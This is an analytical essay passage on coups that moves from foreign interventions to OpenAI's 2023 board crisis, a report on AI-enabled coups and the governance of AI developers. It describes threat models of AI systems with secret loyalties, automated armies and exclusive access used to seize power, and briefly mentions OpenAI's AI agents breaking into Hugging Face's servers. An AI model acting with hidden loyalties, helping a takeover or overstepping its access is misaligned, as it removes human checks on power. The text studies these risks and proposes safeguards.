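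Foreign troops are less likely than a local presidential guard to replace the ruler they protect, since a Russian officer, for example, could hardly make himself president of Niger. But a foreign government can withdraw its troops or back a rival, as France did against Bokassa. A ruler who relies on foreign troops also has less reason to address his own soldiers' complaints, which remain after a mutiny is over.

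### When events and governments abroad affect a coup

Plotters copy a foreign coup only if they could already stage their own but are unsure what would follow. They must learn something from it that they could not learn from their own country's history, such as how a new ruler can survive without Western aid. They must also think their circumstances are similar enough for the lesson to apply.

To cause a cluster of coups, a common shock has to reach several countries at about the same time and weaken governments that were already vulnerable. If the countries are merely similar, coups can cluster without a shock or contact between plotters, and stopping one coup will not protect the next country.

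Sanctions can deter a coup only if plotters expect them before acting, value what they would lose, and have no other patron who would replace it. Plotters also need a tolerable alternative to the coup, because someone who expects to be imprisoned soon will worry less about a later loss of aid.

A foreign government can save a ruler by force only if it wants that particular ruler to survive and has troops close enough to arrive before the army settles on a winner. Intervention works best if the ruler is free to ask for help and some local units are still resisting. The ruler doesn't have to be legitimate, and the same kind of help saved an elected president in Benin and a coup leader in Niger.

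## OpenAI 2023: a chief executive removed and restored in five days

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, backed Altman while the staff were still choosing sides. In Benin in 2025, an outside power likewise backed the leader while others were undecided.

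OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the whole organization and had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, so the dismissal was not a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) still applied the word to the board's decision, while Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a coup against the board.

### From the dismissal to the settlement

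On 16 November, four of the six directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the independent directors Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman.

The board's public statement, which OpenAI (2023) published the next day, said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. It also said that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but stay at the company. Brockman and three others, including the director of research, quit that day. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did, according to GeekWire.

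Over the weekend, Altman's supporters pressed the directors to reinstate him. The directors refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch (Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft "together with colleagues".

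Employees then published a letter to the board, threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed two new independent directors, and all its current members resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in full and reports nearly 500 signatures. By late that afternoon there were 738, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 by the end of the day, or 97 percent of about 770 employees. The signatories included Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

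The other three directors held out until Tuesday night. Under the settlement, Altman returned as chief executive but faced an internal investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as new directors.

### Who prepared the removal

Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in 2026, made public much of what had happened in private. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

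In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until several directors had left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, so he did not send him the memo.

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that she criticized Altman's management in writing a year earlier, gave Sutskever much of his material, and then publicly backed Altman's return. Her testimony suggests that she distrusted Altman but feared the company would collapse without him. According to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, she said he had misled her about whether a new model needed a safety review.

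Toner said in 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety. The two overlap because a board cannot oversee safety if its chief executive misinforms it. She also testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter.

Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The trial did not settle who was right. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). His lawsuit was also about OpenAI's conversion into a profit-making business, not about whether the directors should have dismissed Altman.

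### Directors who overreached, or a leader who escaped oversight

The case against the directors is mainly about how they acted. They dismissed the head of a company with millions of users based on a memo whose author had not checked its claims with several of the people it mentioned. They then gave staff no written evidence, even after repeated requests. Sutskever later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Murati complained in 2024 that the board "didn't have accountability to anybody but themselves" (Fortune, 2024).

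OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit in charge so that its mission, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) should benefit all humanity, would come before profit. Independent directors held no shares for the same reason. The directors' defenders can argue that such a board has no real authority if it cannot dismiss a chief executive it believes is misleading it. Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer told her she would breach her duties if she did not resign immediately, because the dismissal might ruin the company (Fortune (2023)). Under that argument, the board could not use its legal power to dismiss a chief executive who had enough support.

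Murati and Sutskever both supported Altman's return, yet they later repeated their main criticisms of him under oath, which makes it hard to argue that the directors' concerns were a pretext. Even so, the directors were unwise to fire him without preparing an explanation that staff would believe.

### A majority on the board, but not outside it

The directors made much the same mistake as Khrushchev's opponents in 1957, who won a majority of the ruling committee but had not secured support outside it. Unlike Khrushchev, Altman had no larger body to appeal to, since employees had no vote. But employees could leave, and the company could not operate without them.

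Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors also had not consulted Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money. They chose Murati, a respected insider, as interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate before she would serve, and that Murati did not realize her own support would help make it look legitimate.

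Secrecy explains part of this failure. Asking more executives for support would have increased the risk that Altman found out. But the directors could have prepared a detailed explanation without telling anyone else. They could also have asked Murati beforehand whether she would tell staff about her part in the decision.

### What undecided employees could see

Most employees knew little about the dispute, so they had to judge the directors' case by what other people did. On the first night they saw senior colleagues resign. Over the weekend, hundreds posted hearts and the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online. These posts were public, like a mass protest, so each employee knew that colleagues had seen them too.

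The letter showed how large this support was. Murati signed first. Sutskever's signature was probably even more informative, because he had voted for the dismissal and knew the evidence behind it. That Monday morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning, and gave Sutskever's signature as the reason.

Toner said of Murati that "she didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that Murati's own choice could influence the outcome. Several of Spain's regional commanders were in a similar position in 1981. The directors had formal authority, as King Juan Carlos did, but they used it less effectively. On Sunday they repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their oversight, again without giving examples, and appointed their second interim chief executive in three days.

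The near-unanimous count of signatures overstates how much employees trusted Altman, because some signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

### How Microsoft's offer changed the threat

Threatening to resign is more convincing when a good job is waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee values staying at OpenAI under the board at 70 if most colleagues stay and at 10 if most leave. Leaving for an uncertain job is worth 30. If the employee thinks colleagues will leave with probability *q*, leaving is better when

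30 > 10*q* + 70(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 67 percent. If Microsoft's offer raises the value of leaving to 60, the threshold falls to 17 percent. An employee who thinks a mass departure is unlikely will now join it, and because everyone knows that colleagues have the same offer, a mass departure becomes more likely.

By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing a new company to house the team (Luciano-Adams, 2026, in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Nadella and Altman that paying employees for their stakes in OpenAI would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The next day, Scott publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who moved (Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*).

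Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that he wanted to stop employees from leaving for rivals or a new company. Even if that was the reason for Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff, the offer would still strengthen Altman's position. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave and changed how the directors thought they could best pursue the nonprofit's mission.

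Her second point may explain why the directors gave in. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Directors who believed that would not yield just to save the company. But if the whole staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same work without a nonprofit board overseeing them. The directors also briefly discussed a merger in which the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that practical obstacles ended the talks.

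Nobody knows how many employees would have left. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays a Business Insider report in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff". Some staff apparently disliked the idea of working at Microsoft. The threat worked anyway, because the directors could not test it without risking the company.

### The pending share sale

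Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* estimated that key employees' shares would have been worth at least $10 million each.

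Losing the sale made staying under the board less attractive. If the loss cuts the value of staying with most colleagues from 70 to 50 in the example, an employee with Microsoft's offer would rather leave even if nobody else does. The sale also gave employees a financial interest that the independent directors lacked, because they had no shares to sell. The rule that protected the directors' judgement from financial pressure may have made it harder for them to foresee how staff would react.

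It is hard to say how much the money mattered, because an employee who cared only about money and one who cared only about OpenAI's survival would both have signed. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his shares and had changed sides to save the company.

### The people and the rules since 2023

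Several people who had worried about Altman's leadership or OpenAI's approach to safety left within a year. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team researching how to control very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike said that management had not given the team the promised resources (Fortune (2024)). OpenAI then disbanded the team. Murati and two other senior staff left that September.

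These departures are weak evidence of a purge. Sutskever said he left because he had an idea better suited to a new company. By an informal and probably incomplete count from September 2024, at least 19 of the 68 employees who had not signed the last leaked copy of the letter had left, compared with 24 of the first 505 signers. The company may have pushed critics out, or people who already disagreed with its direction may have been less likely to sign and more likely to leave.

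Nadella helped choose the new board. He acknowledged vetoing some candidates and approving others, and said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors. Taylor had said in November 2023 that he would step away after the transition (Taylor (2023)), but he was still chairman in May 2026, by which time Altman was a director again.

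In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Next Web reports that Microsoft holds 27 percent of it and the nonprofit 26 percent. The new terms also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology after OpenAI reaches AGI, rights that the original agreements had excluded (Piedmont Exedra).

Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board still controls the company. The nonprofit and the company have the same directors, except that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the nonprofit's board (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). If Taylor is right, the nonprofit's directors can still overrule the company. But they also run the company, and they know that most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

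### How far the comparison with coups goes

The directors risked much less than soldiers do. They lost their seats, but nobody faced prison or death. If the colonel in the earlier example had nothing to lose by failing (a value of 0), he would have needed only a 10 percent chance of success instead of 70 percent. People who risk only a job can reasonably act on poor odds, so weak preparation may be more common among directors than among soldiers.

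This was also a single event in which the public signals, Microsoft's offer and the share sale all favoured Altman at once, so nobody can tell whether he would have returned without one of them. The case is well known because the dismissal failed so publicly, which means it provides little evidence of how often boards remove a chief executive without a revolt.

OpenAI's staff decided the dispute by threatening to leave, as Portugal's captains had in 1973. They had that leverage because the company still needed them to build and run its AI systems. No one used those systems to decide the dispute, and winning it did not give anyone control of a state.

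## AI-enabled coups: what changes when fewer people are needed

OpenAI's staff could bring Altman back because the company could not run without them. If AI systems had been able to do their jobs, the directors could have let them leave. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole countries. It argues that even dictators have always needed many people to fight, administer and work for them, and that advanced AI could end that need. Forethought, a research institute, published the report in April 2025. Those who commented on it included Erica De Bruin, who studies how rulers use rival armed forces, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman.

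### Who might attempt one

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using advanced AI for work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They don't estimate how many such people would want to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, someone starts with a much smaller aim than seizing power.

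A takeover by a head of state is a self-coup, also called an executive coup. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson names Venezuela as the best past example. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, and nobody can name the day the coup happened.

The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Some of the scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues described both as far beyond the systems of early 2025 but plausible within five or ten years.

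They also estimate how much work such AI could do if it used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. They take a forecast of the computing power of the largest AI company in 2030, about 10²³ operations a second, and divide it by high and low estimates for one brain:

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies, or 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as many as an average American worker, so the total is equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The low estimate is only a quarter of that, so the calculation doesn't show that one company could do more research and development than the rest of the world. But a company could direct all its AI to one subject, such as weapons design, and far fewer than 20 million people work on any single subject.

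### Loyalty and access

One of the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify is singular loyalty, which means that AI systems openly obey one leader above everyone else. Heads of state are well placed to demand it because they often already command the armed forces. Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow military robots that simply obey the president, although he thinks the Constitution clearly intends to limit such control. A war or an emergency could also rush a government into using AI before anyone had decided which orders the AI should refuse.

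Another is secret loyalty, in which the system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. This would suit company leaders, who have no legal claim to command an army. It is also much harder technically, and Davidson thought a company would struggle to get away with it using the AI of the time.

The last is exclusive access, where a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. A company has this whenever it has built a system but not released it, while a government would have to intervene heavily in the developer's work to get it. Davidson doubts that exclusive access alone would be enough for an executive coup, unless the AI were powerful enough to create a new armed force quickly. He thinks a leader would more likely use it to get obedient systems into the army and the government.

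### Whose refusal would stop mattering

Many groups can now stop or reverse a seizure of power by withholding their cooperation.

| Group | What its members can do now | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Refuse orders, or wait | An armoured division stood down in Spain in 1981 |
| Officials | Refuse, delay or expose an order | The US attorney general resigned in 1973 rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon |
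| Workers and citizens | Strike, protest or refuse to deal with new rulers | A military government in Ghana gave up power amid widespread discontent |
| Staff of AI developers | Resign, or report what they have seen | OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 |
| The ruler's allies | Remove the ruler | Khrushchev's colleagues did so in 1964 |

AI that could do these people's work would weaken each of these checks. Davidson and colleagues point out that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped with AI. Svolik's contested dictatorships, in which allies can still threaten the ruler, would then become much rarer.

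A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each recruit has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, a figure invented for illustration. With 30 recruits, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent. With three, it is 86 percent. The colonel in the earlier example needed a 70 percent chance of success, so he could recruit at most six people, even if nothing else could go wrong. Few colonels could take a capital with six people, but one who controlled an automated force might. Plotters also tend to approach the people they trust most first, so the advantage of a small plot is probably larger than in this example.

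### Small forces and the soldiers who stand by

Coups have never needed most of an army to take part. Davidson and colleagues cite two examples from De Bruin's work, in which 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. But for such coups to succeed, thousands of other soldiers had to not intervene.

Filan asked how a third of an army could defeat the other two thirds. Davidson drew on Singh's theory that officers try to join the side they expect to win. The larger group may prefer the old government but not know that it is the larger group. Davidson described a tactic from Singh's book in which plotters gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup. If no one objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

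Davidson suggests that an automated army could fall in much the same way. If a tenth of it obeyed the plotter and the rest stood aside in any constitutional crisis, the tenth would be enough. Spain's undecided commanders, however, were open to persuasion, and the king spent an evening telephoning them. Neither side could persuade a system that follows a fixed rule, whether the rule is to stand aside or to defend the constitution. The outcome would depend more on choices the system's designers made long before the coup.

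Expectations would still matter wherever people commanded some of the forces, and AI could influence what those people believed. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to convince them all at the same time that the coup had succeeded.

### Which predictors would lose weight

Portugal's captains organized because a decree threatened their careers. An automated army would have fewer soldiers with such grievances. Slow growth might also matter less, if it leads to coups partly because governments run out of money to pay soldiers. AI could therefore make coups by discontented soldiers rarer while making coups by leaders easier, so a fall in the number of coups would not show that the danger had passed.

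Mass protest can force commanders to choose a side, but only if the ruler needs their soldiers to clear the streets. Protesters could still influence any officials or officers whose cooperation the ruler needed. Strikes would be less effective if AI could do the strikers' work.

Motives at the top would matter as much as before. Zimbabwe's generals acted because they expected to lose their positions, and a company executive or president in the same situation would have the same reason to strike first. But the chance of success, *p*, would depend less on how many people share a grievance and more on who can give orders to the AI, who can alter it, and whether anyone else can inspect it. Coup researchers have no worldwide data on any of these.

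All of this assumes nearly complete automation. As long as AI can do only part of the work, the people who remain may become more powerful, because each is harder to replace. An army that needs 50 technicians to keep its robots running can lose more from ten resignations than an army of 50,000 soldiers. People's ability to block a coup by refusing to cooperate would disappear only when the last essential people became replaceable, which might be hard to notice in advance.

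### Whether rivals would have the same AI

A plotter gains little from powerful AI if opponents have it too. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile updated in December 2025, takes this objection seriously. If AI speeds up its own development only slightly, slower developers can catch up, so no developer will keep a large lead. Competition may also put capable systems in many people's hands. One of the coup report's three authors wrote the profile, so it is not an independent critique.

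Davidson replies that equally good AI doesn't give people equal authority. A government owns its military robots and decides which software runs on them. An opposition party with an equally good system could analyse the situation and recommend a response, but it couldn't install its own software on the army's machines. This argument is convincing when a head of state attempts the coup, but much less so when a company does, because the company's advantage would come mainly from having better AI than everyone else.

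Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is an early example of exclusive access. Because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, the company gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks.

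A lead in AI capabilities is unlikely to last, because competitors will probably build models with similar abilities, and anyone may eventually be able to download one. But a coup can be over in a day, so an advantage in hacking could matter even if it lasted only weeks, provided that the armed forces already depended on hackable systems.

Project Glasswing also resembles a proposal Davidson and colleagues had made a year earlier to use powerful hacking abilities to secure critical systems before releasing those abilities widely. If defenders repair their software first, a small group has less chance of disabling it at a decisive moment. But a private company chose which organizations could prepare, and its own staff had access throughout. Restricting access reduced the danger from outsiders but left the developer with an ability that few others had.

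### Soldiers, factories and competing suppliers

Companies have long made decisive weapons, but Davidson told Filan that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup. He said this was because weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the state and committed to the law, and because several competing companies supply each army. AI could remove both obstacles if robots replaced the soldiers and one developer's systems designed most of the weapons.

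An automated army would require much more than capable software. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 once production expands, but they acknowledge that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress. Someone must also build the machines, supply parts and maintain them. Davidson concedes that an automated army would consist of hundreds of specialized systems rather than identical robot soldiers. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. He thinks these obstacles might make a coup by a company impossible. They would hinder a head of state much less, because the armed forces would build and maintain the machines for the government.

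Competing developers could also check one another. Davidson thinks that even two would help a great deal, because each could inspect the other's AI, and an army could let one company's AI shut down machines run by the other's. The two developers would have to be independent. If five contractors all design weapons with the same developer's AI, a hidden fault in that AI could affect the weapons from all five.

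A plotter might also distrust the AI. Filan argued that anyone who builds a system with hidden loyalties should worry that it also has loyalties they don't know about, and that a comfortable executive would be unwise to accept even a 5 percent chance of handing power to a machine. Davidson replied that a company that had already judged its AI safe enough to release would have accepted much of this risk. He agreed that a plotter would probably have to get the AI into the armed forces faster than competitors did, which would add to the risk and might deter some people.

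### States, companies and a rough probability

A government can use its courts, police and army to seize an AI company's offices and data centres. Companies have occasionally helped to arrange coups, but Davidson's example is rich American fruit companies in much poorer countries. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the mercenary company Wagner, marched towards Moscow in 2023 with thousands of armed men and still gave up.

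This is a good reason to think a company coup would be difficult, but it makes an executive coup more worrying, because a head of state would already have all those advantages. A president could also demand obedient AI in public and call it lawful, so there would be no secret to discover. Davidson thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at very high risk of an executive coup, although he notes that in China it might only strengthen the existing system.

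Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that two of the necessary steps might each have a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher because a coup could come from either a company or the government. Nobody can check his estimate against the coup record, which contains no AI-enabled coups. It also can't be compared with the base rate of coup attempts, because he gave no time period and was estimating successful takeovers.

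### Whether the warning makes things worse

People who hear that someone else may soon seize power have a reason to seize it first. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that publicity about the danger could start such a race, give ambitious people ideas and provoke opposition to safeguards. The history of coups supports this concern, since leaders who fear a plot may begin a purge, and people who expect to be purged may then plot against them.

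A government could also use the warning to justify taking control of AI developers. Closer supervision would make a coup by a company harder, but it could give officials the exclusive access they would need to stage their own. A leader might appoint political allies as supervisors and sincerely believe that this made the country safer. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers require it. Davidson told Filan that a carefully designed project could still be safer than the weak controls in place at the time, though he would prefer several regulated developers.

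The profile recommends focusing on work that is hard to misuse, and it rates audits and transparency measures as safer than detailed studies of how a takeover might happen. This reduces the risk of misuse but does not remove it, because people cannot build support for safeguards without explaining what they are for. Concentrating control also has a real advantage, since a single developer would have less reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. Anyone who thinks neglected safety is the greater danger could reasonably accept a higher risk of a coup.

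### Safeguards and the findings behind them

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to recreate checks that human reluctance now provides. The table matches the main safeguards to findings about past coups.

| Safeguard | What it would preserve | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI refuses illegal orders and requests to help with a coup | The reluctance of soldiers and officials | Spain's armoured division stood down when its commander doubted his orders |
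| No single person commands enough military AI for a coup | The need to win over other commanders | Singh: coups usually depend on coordination among officers |
| Armies use AI from several independent developers | A force able to resist | De Bruin: rival forces make attempts less likely to succeed |
| Developers share their best systems with legislatures, auditors and other public bodies | Other people's ability to respond | Svolik: allies restrain a ruler only if they can credibly threaten removal |
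| Auditors check for hidden loyalties, and developers disclose how they use computing power | Early warning | Boix and Svolik: regular information makes power-sharing more stable |

These findings come from human institutions, so they support the safeguards only by analogy. De Bruin found that creating a rival force can provoke the existing army into a coup attempt. A developer about to lose its monopoly on military AI might likewise have a reason to act before a competitor's systems arrived, so using several suppliers from the start would be safer.

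A leader who wanted power could try to remove the safeguards first, but Davidson and colleagues argue that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a government and a developer, can't be changed without the other party's consent. They also expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance appeared. A safeguard that lowers *p* in the earlier formula can deter such people even if a determined plotter could get around it.

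The rule that AI should follow the law is the hardest to specify, because coup leaders often claim to be acting legally, as Zimbabwe's generals did in 2017. Davidson suggests that AI could predict how judges acting in good faith would rule, and act accordingly. Filan also worries that AI could obey the law too strictly, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson admits that he has not thought much about how often lawbreaking has done good. He points out that a country that automates its army has to decide in advance which side the army would take in such a dispute, even if nobody realizes it.

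## Which coup predictors have a counterpart among AI insiders

Until AI can run armies and governments by itself, anyone who wants to use AI to seize power will depend on AI insiders: a developer's staff, its leaders or state officials. Each predictor of past coups worked through a mechanism that required certain conditions, so it should apply only to insiders for whom those conditions hold.

### Earlier attempts

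One coup can lead to another if people learn from it that they could succeed, and if they still have access to force. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, which gave other directors little reason to try to remove a CEO. Staff learned that threatening to resign together can reverse a board's decision, but such a threat wouldn't help them take over a state.

Among state officials, a recent coup attempt still predicts another. If an army has recently attempted a coup, its government does not reduce that risk by acquiring a frontier AI system. An outside observer could check whether people who took part in a failed attempt still have access to weapons or AI.

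### Economic stress

Slow growth probably leads to coups partly because governments run short of money to pay their soldiers. AI staff can usually find another well-paid job, so a developer in financial trouble would be more likely to lose its staff than to face a revolt.

Leaders have more to lose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If revenue stopped growing, a company with commitments that large could get into trouble quickly, and a leader about to lose the company might take risks. But that leader would also lose the computing power that an AI-enabled coup requires. In the earlier formula, both *S*, the value of the status quo, and *p*, the chance of success, would fall.

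Recessions seem to matter most for coups in poor countries, which don't have frontier developers. Cash reserves and missed payments are easy to observe, but they are probably weak predictors of a coup.

### Professional grievance

Portugal's captains shared a professional identity, were hard to replace, commanded troops and had no effective way to complain. Many AI researchers also have a strong professional identity and are hard to replace, but they have other ways to respond to a grievance, as a recent dispute at OpenAI shows.

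On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). A week later, they denied wrongdoing in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, and denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

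Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

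Korbak and OpenAI both say the issue was how he handled information. They disagree about whether he broke a rule and why the company acted. OpenAI did not give further details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

The researchers could publish their complaint and look for work elsewhere, which the captains could not easily do. AI staff also command no troops, but one person acting alone could use their access to copy a system or disable its safeguards. A grievance at a developer is therefore more likely to end in resignations, a public letter or a leak than in an organized seizure of power.

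Soldiers and intelligence officers with access to a government's AI fit the original pattern better. In either group, observers could look at how many people resign and whether complaints get a serious answer.

### Personal control

Several founders have control that resembles personalist rule. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta while owning less than 15 percent of its shares. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026.

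Anthropic divides control among more people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a single special share to be held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of some directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the board. Anthropic planned to issue the share immediately before its stock-market listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that the listing closed on 20 November.

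Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. No single founder therefore has Zuckerberg's voting power, and the arrangement is closer to a ruling council than to personalist rule. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group.

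Insiders who cannot replace a personalist ruler may turn to riskier methods, but a company's staff and executives can leave. The greater danger is that a leader who chooses the directors and the head of security will misuse the company's AI, since fewer people could stop them. The coup rates for personalist regimes do not measure that danger because they leave out self-coups.

A head of state with personal control over the army and its AI systems meets the original conditions more fully. A company's voting rights are public once it lists its shares. It is harder to find out who can give orders to a developer's security team, but this may matter more.

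### Broken power-sharing

Svolik's two conditions, that allies have power of their own and can see what the leader is doing, could also apply to the people who run an AI developer.

Anthropic's trust formally has that kind of power. But the filing gives it no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out, so trustees have to learn about problems from directors or others inside the company. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it more a body for good governance than for AI safety. Anthropic says the trust is meant to combine expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees Lichtenberg lists are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Their backgrounds partly support Mowshowitz's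 view, although trustees don't need to be AI researchers to ask hard questions.

Minor details can decide who has the final say. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, the trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three. A vacancy can therefore leave a formal majority without control, even if nobody intends it. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check how the trust's powers might end.

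The bargain mostly excludes staff. Anthropic gives non-founder employees a class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

Ministers and generals who share power with a head of state are in the situation Svolik described, and AI could make it worse by letting the ruler replace them. In both companies and governments, warning signs would include seats left vacant, changes to the rules for removing a leader, and security reports that go to only one person.

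### Succession

An unsettled succession is most dangerous when no rule binds the choice of successor and the losing side still controls force.

Anthropic has a rule for part of this problem. If fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds the founders' share, and this lasts for 90 days, the share disappears. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. As under primogeniture, people know the rule in advance but not when it will apply. If only three founders remained, any one of them could end the founders' control by leaving, and the other two would have strong reasons to prevent it. Unlike Zimbabwe's generals, who had soldiers, they would have to fight with lawyers and votes.

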